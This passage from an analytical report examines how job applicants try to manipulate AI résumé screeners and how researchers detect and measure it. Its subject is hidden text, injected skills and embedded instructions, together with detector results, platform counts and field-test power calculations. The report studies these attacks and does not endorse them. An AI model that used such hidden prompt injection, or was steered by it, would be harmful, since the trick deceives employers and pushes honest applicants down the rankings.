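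They also prove that if the employer keeps rewriting and rescoring, the influence of the applicant's own tool eventually disappears. This result requires the employer's model to be at least as strong as the applicants' best model. The employer's model can meet both conditions only if the two models are equally strong.

Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 résumés from designers and project managers. In one test, half of the applicants used GPT-4o, the same model the employer used, and half used no AI. For the design job, the share of qualified applicants accepted rose from 22% to 38%, and the gap between the two halves fell from 27 percentage points to 1. For the project management job, the share rose only from 11% to 14%, and the gap fell from 10 points to 5. The employer still rejected most qualified applicants because it insisted on almost no unqualified hires.

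When the second half used GPT-4o-mini, which was then free, the gap was at most 4 points even under ordinary screening, and the scheme barely changed it. Word-comparison software, not an LLM, scored the résumés. The scheme might help more with an LLM screener that favours machine-written text, since it would give every applicant a machine-written version, but this is untested. It would not remove false claims, because the employer's rewrite would repeat Carver's claim to a certificate Carver does not have.

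### Where editing becomes manipulation

Cohen and colleagues call any use of an LLM to improve a résumé "manipulation", a word many applicants would reasonably object to. Their prompt forbade the model to add facts, and they note that career coaches now recommend these tools.

The applicants' first argument is that screening software can reject qualified people. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites a Harvard Business School study in which 88% of executives believed their tracking systems were unintentionally filtering out such people. Applicants can't see the criteria or correct a mistake. When Carver uses the advertisement's term for her work, she makes an accurate description easier for the employer to find. People with money or well-placed friends have always had help with their applications, and a chatbot offers similar help to someone who writes poorly or in a second language.

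Screeners also react to differences that applicants didn't intend. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates and changed their presentation but not their qualifications. They then compared pairs of candidates on six small open models. Changing the presentation of both résumés altered the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons. These figures include cases where a tie became a narrow lead, so they overstate how often one candidate overtook another. The paper breaks down the results for only one model, on which AI polishing altered 40% of results and the kind of layout damage that file conversion can cause altered 47%. Applicants who tidy their résumés for such a system may therefore only be protecting them from accidental layout damage.

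Employers can answer that they learn less about an applicant from clear writing now that anyone can produce it in seconds. In an earlier experiment by Cohen and colleagues, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote unqualified résumés for a product manager job, and the rewritten résumés scored about the same as qualified ones in their original form. Pagan and colleagues also cite evidence from a live freelance marketplace that AI made written applications less informative. An employer may therefore interview the wrong people even if no applicant has lied.

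This is a real drawback, but it does not make honest editing cheating. Deception is a better test of cheating than the use of AI. Hidden instructions, invented experience and keywords with no experience behind them are deceptive because they work only if the employer does not know what the applicant did. Rewording a true fact is acceptable, whether a person or a model does it.

Some tactics are hard to classify as deception. The empty praise that worked so well on DeepSeek-V3.2 in the test by Baxi and colleagues contained no specific falsehood, and recruiters read similar boasts every day. An applicant who picks a chatbot because the employer's screener scores its style highly has not clearly deceived anyone either. The employer can best deal with both tactics by choosing a screener that is less susceptible to them.

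## Evidence from hiring platforms, product audits and applicant reports

Laboratory tests show how models respond to added text, but not how often applicants add it or whether it gets them interviews. Hiring platforms can count how many of the files they receive contain hidden text, and economists have used a freelance marketplace's records to study how employers respond to AI-written cover letters. Almost all the evidence on whether hidden text leads to interviews comes from applicants' accounts.

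### Hidden text in nearly 200,000 résumés

Zhang and colleagues made the most careful count, using 196,682 résumés they obtained from hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs, and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several applicant tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

Their rule-based detector searches for text that a reader would miss, such as words in a tiny font or in a colour close to the background. It flags about 2% of résumés, and an LLM then classifies each suspicious passage as attempted manipulation or an accident. Their other detector compares images of the pages with the extracted text. The researchers ran both on 62,029 résumés from the matching product and checked some of the results by hand.

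| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as hidden manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

A detector's precision is the share of flagged résumés that contain hidden manipulation. The rule-based detector flagged 793 résumés, of which an estimated 683 (517 + 0.6 × 276) were real cases, giving a precision of 86.1%. The same calculation for image comparison gives (517 + 41)/602, or 92.7%. The researchers used the rule-based detector for the full count because it would cost about $20, compared with $2,680 for image comparison.

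The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03%. If its precision was 86.1% throughout, about 1,750 of these were real cases, or 0.9% of all résumés. But the researchers checked its precision only on files from the matching product, and it may differ on the older files.

Zhang and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because the detector misses some hidden text. The hand check was too small to measure precisely how much it misses. If 3% of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would include none about 5% of the time. Three per cent of 61,151 is about 1,800 résumés, more than twice the roughly 720 real cases the two detectors found between them. The true rate among these résumés could therefore be anywhere from 1.2% to 4%.

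The overlap between the detectors suggests a rate near the bottom of that range. Image comparison found 558 real cases and the rule-based detector found 683, including 517 that both found. If the detectors' misses were unrelated, both would have missed only about 13 cases. The real number is probably higher, since both detectors relied on GPT-5 and may have missed some of the same kinds of cases.

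The researchers also tried three general-purpose tools for finding prompt injection on the same material, and all did badly. Of 10,000 résumés, 100 had confirmed hidden text. One tool found five of these, another found seven, and the third found 87 but also flagged nearly all the clean résumés. Most such tools search for commands, and hidden skills look just like skills an applicant has listed openly.

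### What applicants hide, and who hides it

Data injection accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching product and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems. The injected text was most often a hidden list of skills, but some applicants hid invented experience, a certificate or requirements copied from the job advertisement.

Only about 140 résumés, or 0.07% of the total, contained a hidden instruction. Duke University describes the whole 1% as résumés with hidden instructions, which overstates the number about fourteenfold. The flagged files from the matching product are more recent, and a larger share of them contained instructions, which Zhang and colleagues take as a possible sign of growth. But the two sets also came from different sources, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

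Applicants with different occupations and levels of education hid text in their résumés. Technology workers accounted for the most cases, mainly because they submitted the most résumés. Applicants with master's degrees hid text slightly more often than those with bachelor's degrees (1.26% and 1.07% in the matching data). Those with doctorates had the lowest rate, about 0.6%, but this is based on only 12 cases.

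A file also does not reveal who put the text there. In *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), Max Leaming of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup suggests that some of it comes from recruiters or from services that send out résumés for applicants. Recruiters have a motive because they often earn money when a candidate gets the job.

Duke University's announcement quotes one of the researchers as saying that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago. The study contains no evidence for or against this claim, because the résumés did not include a record of employers' decisions.

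### A falling rate and rising numbers

Data from Zhang and colleagues show a rise in hidden text followed by a fall. In the tracking-system files, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, and Barach repeats the claim.

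The fall is probably too large to be chance. If the tracking-system files were spread evenly over time, each half-year contained about 8,700 résumés, and the number flagged fell from about 105 to 58. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers have learned about the trick. Applicants may also have started hiding text in ways the detector misses, or the mix of employers in the data may have changed.

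Duke University reports that the estimated number of altered résumés in the matching product still rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. If the rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% over that period, the number of résumés handled each month must have grown about tenfold. The sevenfold rise therefore mostly reflects growth in hireEZ's business. It means there are more altered files to check, but it does not mean that applicants have become more likely to cheat.

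### Counts from other companies

The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. Greenhouse handles about 300 million applications a year, so this would amount to about three million altered applications a year. The estimate is close to hireEZ's count.

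ManpowerGroup reported a much higher rate, finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Leaming told Dodds that the percentage of all the company's résumés with hidden text is probably in single digits, so the scanned résumés may not be typical.

ManpowerGroup may also count all hidden text, including text that wasn't meant to manipulate a screener. At hireEZ, the visual rules flagged about twice as many résumés as the LLM then judged to be manipulation. Innocent text could explain part of the gap between 1% and 10%, but probably not all of it. Zhang and colleagues have published their method in more detail than Greenhouse or ManpowerGroup, so 1% remains the better estimate.

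### Outside audits of commercial products

Some researchers have tested commercial hiring tools without the vendor's help. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer a job seeker's personality from a résumé or a social media profile. The researchers changed features of the input that should not matter, one at a time, and compared the resulting scores. A tool passed a test if the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.90 on every trait and neither set was significantly higher. Specialists in psychological testing recommend 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals.

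Crystal failed a test that compared its scores for the same résumé submitted as a PDF and as plain text. The companion paper, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), reports correlations between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the trait, in an audit that used material from 94 participants. Humantic AI passed this test but failed another, in which the résumés differed only in whether they included the applicant's LinkedIn URL. Its correlations ranged from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.69.

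Rhea and colleagues traced the problem to the way Humantic AI stores information. When a résumé contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, the tool linked the two permanently, sometimes incorrectly. It then took its information from elsewhere instead of from the résumé. An auditor who submitted two versions of Carver's application to such a tool under the same email address might find no difference because the tool had not used the text of either.

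The researchers also submitted identical files twice in quick succession, and both tools gave stable scores. Random variation therefore can't explain the failures, whereas many laboratory tests of language models didn't rule it out. After 31 days, however, Humantic AI's scores for the same input had changed too much to pass. An auditor who sends two versions weeks apart could therefore mistake a change in the product for an effect of the text.

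Both tools came out before LLM screeners were common, and the audit did not link their scores to hiring decisions. But it shows that an outsider can measure how a commercial tool responds to irrelevant changes. Doing so unnoticed is harder, since a vendor spotted the audit after a week.

A later audit, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, came closer to testing manipulability. The British charity examined platforms that score applicants with AI, including Manatal and Talenteria. It set up job listings as an employer would and applied to them with invented candidates, so it could see the scores directly. It created ten identical listings and ten identical candidates to check whether the same CV always got the same score. It also had one candidate apply repeatedly to the same listing, according to a technical annex (Privacy International, 2026).

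Its most relevant test compared an AI-generated CV full of generic keywords from the job description with a human-written CV full of specific examples. An applicant could realistically face this choice, but the CVs differed in authorship, keywords and detail, so a higher score for the AI-generated CV could be due to any of these differences. Rhea and colleagues avoided this problem by changing one feature at a time.

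Talenteria (2026) replied that the charity had used a free trial several months earlier, and that the company had since updated its AI models and based its scoring more on the job's requirements. It also said it could not comment conclusively on each result without the test data. Any vendor whose product changes this fast can make a similar reply, and outsiders can check it only by repeating the audit. Auditors who publish their test files make the original results harder for the vendor to dispute.

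Journalists have run much smaller tests. In Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI that control your next job*, Schellmann, a reporter who also worked on the personality-test audit, describes reading a German Wikipedia entry aloud to two automated interview tools. One rated Schellmann's English 6 out of 9. The other, MyInterview, produced a meaningless transcript and a 73% match with the job. Schellmann acknowledges that these tests were not comprehensive. They show that the tools can make gross errors, but not how often.

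### AI-written cover letters on a freelance marketplace

Audits like these measure scores, which employers may ignore. The best evidence on how employers respond to AI-written applications comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short, mostly remote jobs. In April 2023, the site gave workers on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job in one click. Employers could not see who had used it.

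Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 programming and marketing jobs on Freelancer.com. They measured how closely each cover letter was tailored to the job by its cosine similarity to the advertisement, giving more weight to words that are rare in other documents. This is close to what a simple keyword-matching tool does, although here people read the letters and made the decisions.

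Before the tool arrived, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average was 17% more likely to win the job, a rise of only 0.1 percentage points because workers won just 0.6% of the jobs they bid for. The estimate falls by almost half in comparisons between letters by the same worker, so part of the link exists because better workers also write more tailored letters. Galdin and Silbert had reported a similar link on the same site in 2025, using an LLM to judge whether the letter fitted the job.

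Cui and colleagues estimated the tool's effect by comparing how results changed for workers with and without access to it. Using the tool made letters 1.3 standard deviations more tailored. Access to it raised the chance of a callback (on this site, a private conversation with the employer) by 5.2%. This appears to be a relative increase, which would be less than half a percentage point.

The callback result is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, and Cui and colleagues call it suggestive. The figures for tailoring imply that access raised use of the tool by only about 12 percentage points. If access helped only through use, this result implies that using the tool raised callbacks by about 44%. That is much more than the earlier link between tailoring and success would predict, which suggests that the true effect is smaller.

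The change in employers' behaviour is clearer. After the launch, tailoring's correlation with callbacks fell by 52%, and its correlation with job offers became negative. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Experienced employers reacted more strongly than newcomers. Galdin and Silbert also found that tailored letters had lost much of their value.

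This compares two periods, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the site's tool may not have caused all of the change. Employers couldn't tell which letters were AI-written, so workers who tailored their letters without the tool also lost some of the benefit.

This means the effect of visible text on callbacks can change within weeks as more applicants use such text and employers adapt. The effect of hidden text might change differently, because a recruiter who doesn't see the text has no reason to discount it.

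### The claim that 41% of job seekers hide prompts

Fortune (2025) reported that 41% of US job seekers admit to using hidden text to get past AI filters, with rates of 65% in IT and 54% in banking or finance. The 41% figure comes from Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a press release about a survey that included 1,200 US job seekers. That year, however, Greenhouse found tricks in only 1% of the résumés on its own platform.

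Part of the difference is that the survey figure is a share of people, while the platform figure is a share of applications. Someone who hid text once and then sent 50 ordinary applications would count fully in the survey but hardly at all on the platform. But this is unlikely to be the main explanation. If 41% of applicants hid text and everyone sent the same number of applications, a platform rate of 1% would mean that those applicants hid it in only about one application in 40, which is implausible because most people reuse a résumé once they have changed it.

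Missed cases also can't account for the whole gap. Even if the detectors at hireEZ missed the largest number of résumés consistent with the hand check, the rate would be about 4%.

The most likely explanation is that many respondents understood the question differently. An applicant who had added keywords to a résumé, or used a chatbot to write it, might well say yes to a question about getting past AI filters. Greenhouse does not give the wording of the question in its press release or explain how it found the respondents. Another result suggests that people interpreted the questions broadly: 36% said they had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in a video interview. Many of them had probably only blurred their background.

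The survey also found that 22% of US hiring managers had caught applicants hiding prompts. The share of résumés with hidden prompts could still be low, because managers see many résumés. If 1% of résumés contain hidden prompts, a manager who receives 100 résumés has a 63% chance of getting at least one with a hidden prompt.

### Stories of sudden interviews

In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, a recent graduate described applying for roughly 60 psychology jobs and getting one interview. After adding hidden prompts, the graduate applied for about 30 more and got six interviews. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, got five interview invitations within days of uploading an altered résumé to the job site Indeed. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* retells a Reddit post by an applicant who got an interview less than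 24 hours after hiding an instruction, and rightly adds that nobody knows whether the instruction was the cause.

The graduate's story is the most detailed, and the improvement is large. If the hidden text had no effect and the seven interviews fell at random among the 90 applications, six or more would come from the last 30 only about 0.5% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence against chance if a researcher had picked this applicant in advance, but reporters and social media users hear mostly from people with a success to describe. Among 10,000 applicants with similar records who made a useless change, about 50 would see a jump this large by chance, and the rest would have little reason to post about their results.

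The graduate sent the original and altered résumés at different times and to different employers, and some of the later jobs may have been easier to get. Applicants also tend to try a new tactic after a run of bad luck, when their results would probably have improved anyway. The comparison would be informative only if the graduate had chosen at random which employers received the altered résumé.

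Industry opinions are no more reliable. Fortune (2024) quotes a ManpowerGroup executive who said, without giving data, that white text works but accounts for perhaps 10% or 15% of the difference between acceptance and rejection. A year later, Leaming told Dodds that the odds of success had become "incredibly slim" because modern systems detect the text. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, could not think of one legitimate tracking system it would work on. The laboratory results are a reason to doubt such confidence, at least where the text reaches the model.

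Julia Toothacre, a career strategist at ResumeBuilder.com, gave Dodds a good reason hidden text may fail even on a susceptible model. Many recruiters have told Toothacre they rely more on knockout questions, which ask applicants directly whether they meet a requirement and rule out those who don't. If the freight company asks whether Carver has the payroll certificate, hidden text in the résumé won't change the answer.

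Recruiters can also reject applicants if they find hidden text. Peditto says most tracking software makes all the text visible to recruiters. Natalie Park, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the applicants. At least one recruiter rejected Razak for the same reason. Hidden text could therefore raise callbacks at some employers and lower them at others, and an applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the software ignored the text or a recruiter found it.

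## What a paired field test of manipulation could detect, and how many applications it would need

No published study appears to have sent manipulated applications to real employers and counted the replies. Barach's September 2026 review of research on résumé injection lists several laboratory studies and a count of hidden text on a hiring platform, but no field experiment. Zhang and colleagues left field testing to future research because trying hidden text on live screening systems could have harmed applicants or interfered with hiring.

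### The closest experiments so far

Kickresume, which makes AI tools for job seekers, came closest to a paired field test of manipulation in 2026, when it sent 204 applications to live US vacancies, mostly in customer service and sales. It used four résumés, each 51 times. People wrote two of them, and an AI tool wrote the other two, one generic and one tailored to each advertisement. None of the résumés contained hidden text.

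The tailored résumé got positive replies to 18% of applications and the generic one to 10%. That is nine replies against five, with a margin of error on the difference of about 13 percentage points either way, so the gap could be due to chance, though Kickresume attributes it almost entirely to tailoring. Kickresume also sent the résumés in phases, so they went to different vacancies. The best performer, a human-written résumé with a 31% response rate, went out first, before the company ran out of well-matched jobs in New York about a week later. Kickresume acknowledges this problem and calls the exercise observational.

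Two better experiments changed the writing in real people's applications. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) describes an experiment with 480,948 job seekers on an online labour market. Those who received writing help were hired 8% more often, with no evidence that the help deceived employers into hiring weaker people, according to *Algorithmic writing assistance on résumés increases hires*, a summary by CIPD, the British professional body for human resources. In the other experiment, reported in IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances*, some job seekers could use ChatGPT for their cover letters. Recruiters from companies such as Philips and Rabobank scored those letters higher but did not invite their writers to more interviews.

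Both experiments tested honest help that a recruiter could read. They show that researchers can randomise the text of applications in real hiring, and that a better score does not always lead to an interview.

### What carries over from studies of discrimination

Random assignment carries over easily, as the experiments with credentials and AI skills showed. But everyone who opens an application sees the name on it, whereas a hidden sentence reaches a language model only if the employer uses one and its software extracts the sentence and passes it on. A callback gap therefore measures the effect of *sending* the text, which may be much smaller than its effect on a model that receives it, just as a trial can understate a drug's effect when some patients never take the pills.

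The result would also apply only to the text the researchers wrote. Mike Peditto, the recruiting consultant, told Dodds that an applicant would need to know the recruiter's criteria in detail to write an instruction that works on a modern system. If so, a test with generic text would underestimate what a well-informed applicant could achieve.

Choosing the comparison résumé is harder than in a study of names, where one name is replaced with another. A résumé with added text could be compared with one that has no added text or one that has harmless text of the same length. One reason to use harmless text is that models in the Sydney résumé test preferred a résumé with a few extra lines. But if both versions contained hidden text, a recruiter who found it might reject both. The comparison would then not show how much being caught hurts an applicant's chances, which an applicant would also want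 to know.

Matched applications use different layouts so that employers don't notice the pair, but these differences may make the results noisier when software reads the applications. Chen and Xiao found that layout damage alone can change a model's choice between candidates. Random assignment stops such differences from favouring one version on average, but it doesn't remove the noise they add.

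Callbacks remain a sensible outcome because they are what applicants hope to get, and they arrive quickly. About eight in ten of Kickresume's positive replies came within three days and the slowest took 20 days, so Kline and colleagues' 30-day window would probably catch nearly all positive replies. But some applications fail without anyone reading them. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* cites a human resources director who says recruiters often work through applications in batches and stop once they have enough good candidates. If Carver's two applications landed in different batches, their timing could decide which one got a reply.

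The unit of analysis needs the most rethinking. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which uses data from the experiment by Kline and colleagues, explains that they chose each company's 125 vacancies from different counties, partly to avoid sampling several jobs managed by the same person. But a company may use one screening tool in all 125 counties, and one vendor may supply the same model to many companies. Thousands of vacancies could therefore test only a few dozen systems.

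### Unknown screeners and lost text

Researchers who test employers covertly don't know which of them use a language model, and published figures are of little help. The Star, citing the World Economic Forum, reports that roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank résumés. Dodds also cites it for a similar figure, but describes it as the share using "some kind of automated system", which would include old keyword filters. The SHRM surveys imply that only about 10% of organisations screened résumés with AI in early 2025.

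Some employers that use a model will never pass the added text to it. Max Leaming of ManpowerGroup told Dodds that the company extracts only the elements of a résumé it considers important. An added instruction could therefore have no effect at an employer whose model would have followed it.

Hidden skills are more likely than an instruction to reach a language model, but if they raised callbacks, a keyword filter could be responsible instead. If an instruction raised callbacks, that would be better evidence that a model was involved.

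### When paired applications affect each other

Sending two applications to one vacancy can also distort the comparison, because an employer may judge each in light of the other. Phillips (2019), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, found this distortion in several earlier experiments.

A strong applicant could lower or raise the other applicants' chances of a callback. It may take an interview place from another, which Phillips calls displacement. But it may also persuade an employer that the whole pool is worth interviewing, while a weak applicant may lead the employer to advertise again. An earlier draft by Phillips (2017), with the same title, pooled seven experiments that had randomly assigned extra details to each application. Improving one applicant raised the callback rates of the others by 31% of the benefit to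 the improved applicant, so the positive effect outweighed displacement.

Let β be the direct effect of a feature on an applicant's chance of a callback, and let δβ be its effect on another applicant to the same job. If α is the chance when neither applicant has the feature, then in a pair where only one has it:

- the applicant with the feature has a chance of α + β
- the other applicant has a chance of α + δβ

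The measured gap is β(1 − δ), so the experiment understates the direct effect, β, when δ is positive. Phillips estimates in the published article that correcting for this raises measured discrimination by 30% on average, compared with 19% in the draft. These corrections correspond to a δ of about 0.23 and 0.16. Both depend on spillovers being proportional to direct effects, and Phillips found signs that this does not always hold.

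Hidden text should produce less of this distortion, because a recruiter who can't see it has no reason to think better of the other applicants. The manipulated application could still displace its partner, which would make the measured gap too large instead of too small. But if the software scores each application separately, raising one can push its partner down by only one place, which could matter in a pool of ten but rarely would in a pool of several hundred. The effect of visible keyword stuffing is less predictable, because a recruiter who notices one stuffed résumé may become suspicious of the others.

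Braun and colleagues, by contrast, sent four applications to each advertisement and found no sign that they affected one another. Phillips recommends either sending one application to each vacancy or sending several and deciding at random, separately for each application, whether it has the feature. Both designs remove the bias, but the first loses the advantages of comparing two applications to the same job.

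### Covert tests, willing employers and models alone

Only a covert test shows how employers behave when they do not know they are being tested, but it gives researchers the least information about why an application failed. Whether they may run one is a separate question. With an employer's consent, researchers could check whether the text remained after extraction, record the scores and see whether a recruiter opened the file.

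*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) is an example of what researchers can do when a platform cooperates. The study tested AI-led interviews, not manipulation, but it used real vacancies and real applicants, and the researchers could follow people from application to final interview. Two of the four authors are affiliated with the platform, micro1.

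In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant either to recruiters who saw a report on the interview or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based match score. A hiring manager who didn't know about the experiment interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

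The second experiment randomised 34,493 applicants for a junior software job. The platform invited 25,536 of them to an AI interview before recruiters reviewed them, and sent the other 8,957 directly to recruiters. Only a quarter of those invited completed the interview. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, so the main comparison involved only 70 people. The pass rates were 54% with the AI interview and 34% without it, a difference of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8. By the researchers' test, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for candidates' characteristics raised the estimate to 26 points and lowered that probability to 3%.

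The researchers would have needed roughly 95 finalists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points without such adjustments. Randomising more applicants would have helped only if more of them reached the final interview. A field test of manipulation would have the same problem, because most applications never get far enough for the added text to make a visible difference.

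Manipulation can also raise an applicant's match score without improving their chances. In each group of the second experiment, more than 35 candidates already had a perfect score, so an applicant who stuffed a résumé with keywords until it scored perfectly would only have tied with them. Recruiters shortlisted 0.4% of the applicants who went straight to them, so a covert test of that vacancy would have recorded almost no callbacks.

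Consent has drawbacks too. An employer confident in its screening is more likely to agree to a test, and staff who know about the test may look harder for hidden text. Aka and colleagues avoided the second problem at the last stage by not telling the hiring managers about the test. Knowledge at Wharton describes another approach, incentivised résumé rating, in which employers know they are taking part and have a reason to rate the résumés honestly. Judd Kessler, Corinne Low and Colin Sullivan tested it with companies recruiting students. This approach could measure how recruiters react to visible keywords or AI rewriting, but not how software screens résumés before a recruiter sees them.

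Tests of a model alone are cheaper and more precise, but they leave out what happens afterwards. Baxi and colleagues list shortlisting, human review and the effects on honest applicants among the things their ranking experiment did not cover. A covert field test measures the combined result of how many employers have a susceptible tool, how strongly the tool responds and what recruiters do next, but it can't separate these factors.

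### McNemar's test and the number of pairs

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare yes-or-no results in pairs. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the altered application succeeds and *c* the number in which only the unaltered one does. If the added text has no effect, each of these discordant pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

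A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Gao and colleagues used this test on their name-swap data. GPT-3.5-turbo approved only the white candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The statistic is 509²/1,396, or about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The number of pairs a new study needs depends on the discordant share, *d* = (*b* + *c*)/*n*, and the gap, *g* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs. If each pair scores +1 when only the altered application succeeds, −1 when only the unaltered one does, and 0 otherwise, the scores have mean *g* and variance *d* − *g*², which is *d* if there is no effect.

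For a significant result at the 5% level, the average score must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 1.96√(*d*/*n*). For the study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of reaching that threshold when the effect is real, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting *g* equal to the sum of these two distances and solving for *n* gives

*n* = [1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *g*²)]² / *g*².

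*McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses this formula and attributes it to a 1987 article by R. J. Connor.

In the data from Gao and colleagues, *d* is 1,396/24,024, or 5.8%, and *g* is 510/24,024, or 2.1%. The formula gives about 1,010 pairs. A study of that size would yield only about 59 discordant pairs on average, about 40 in one direction and 19 in the other, so its conclusion would depend on a few dozen applications. The full sample could detect a gap of about 0.44 percentage points with the same power.

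Researchers have to supply the discordant share before they have any results. The manual for the *power pairedproportions* command in the statistics program Stata shows researchers entering either the two discordant proportions or their sum. The callback rate alone doesn't determine the discordant share. If each version of an application gets callbacks from 25% of employers, the two versions could get different responses in anywhere from none to half of the pairs.

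### Why a field test needs so many more

An effect on a screening model shrinks at every later stage of hiring. Suppose, for illustration, that added text raises an applicant's chance of passing the screen by 20 percentage points at 10% of employers and has no effect at the rest, and that recruiters call back 30% of the applicants who pass. At the susceptible employers, the callback rate rises by 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points. Across all employers, the average rise is 0.6 points.

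If 6% of pairs are discordant, detecting a 0.6-point effect with 80% power takes about 13,080 pairs, or more than 26,000 applications. This is 13 times as many pairs as in the previous example, although the effect on the susceptible models is nearly ten times as large as the racial gap in GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. The required number of pairs is inversely proportional to the square of the share of susceptible employers, so halving that share quadruples the number. The table keeps the other assumptions fixed.

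| Employers with a susceptible screener | Average effect on callbacks | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 points | 52,300 |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 13,080 |
| 20% | 1.2 points | 3,270 |
| 50% | 3.0 points | 520 |
| 90% | 5.4 points | 160 |

The last two rows understate the number of pairs needed, because a large effect would create more discordant pairs. If a 5.4-point effect came on top of ordinary disagreement in 6% of pairs, the study would need about 300 pairs. Even so, a researcher who believed that 90% of employers had a susceptible screener would plan a study far too small to detect the effect if the true share were 10%.

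The assumed 6% share of discordant pairs may also be too low. Kline and colleagues sent about 41,800 pairs and estimated the racial gap with a standard error of 0.17 points. In a simple paired comparison, the discordant share is roughly the number of pairs times the square of the standard error, which here is 41,800 × 0.0017², or about 12%. At that share, detecting the 0.6-point effect would take about 26,000 pairs. Their experiment, one of the largest of its kind, could have detected an effect of about 0.5 points.

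Sending one application to each vacancy, to avoid the interference Phillips describes, would take about three times as many applications as the paired design. With a callback rate of 24%, as in the same experiment, the variance of the difference between two unrelated applications is 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.36, which is three times the paired figure.

Finding enough vacancies would be difficult. With one pair per vacancy, the example would need 13,080 vacancies, more than the 11,114 jobs that Kline and colleagues applied to over about a year and a half. At Kickresume's pace of 204 applications in two months, the example would take 21 years.

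Researchers could reduce the dilution by applying only to large companies, where AI use is more common, but they would then learn little about small employers. They could also use borderline résumés, because the assumed 20-point effect is possible only for applicants who might either pass or fail, but nobody outside a company knows where its borderline is.

### Clustered data, repeated runs and many comparisons

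The formula assumes that pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each advertisement, so they checked their results by repeatedly resampling whole advertisements and recalculating the gap. Their 95% confidence interval for GPT-3.5-turbo, from 1.82 to 2.43 points, is almost identical to the one calculated by assuming independence, so clustering by advertisement made little difference in that test.

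Correlation between pairs at the same company could matter much more in the field, because the effect of added text would depend on each company's software. A study that sent one pair to each of 125 vacancies at each of 108 companies would have 13,500 pairs. If the 6-point callback effect occurred at a tenth of the companies and the pairs were independent, the study would have 81% power. But the variance of the effect between companies is 0.06² × 0.1 × 0.9, which is about 0.54% of the total variance of 0.06. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pairs per company and ρ is that share. Here the multiplier is 1 + 124 × 0.0054, or 1.67, so the 13,500 pairs are worth only about 8,100 independent ones, and power falls to about 60%. The result would depend heavily on how many susceptible companies happened to be in the sample, where about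 11 would be expected.

Repeated runs average out randomness in a model's answers but add no new applicants or jobs, so they do not solve this problem. Suppose two-thirds of the variance comes from differences between résumé pairs and one-third from random variation between runs. Running 100 pairs ten times each would then be as informative as running 143 different pairs once, not 1,000. Baxi and colleagues ran each of their single-résumé tests 100 times, which makes the results precise for one job and ten synthetic résumés but gives no information about other jobs. At temperature zero, repetition mainly checks whether the provider's system returns the same answer each time.

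Testing several manipulations at once requires still more applications. With four kinds of text, the strict Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each comparison from 5% to 1.25%. Each kind would then need about 18,600 pairs under the assumptions above, or about 74,000 in total if every kind had its own pairs.

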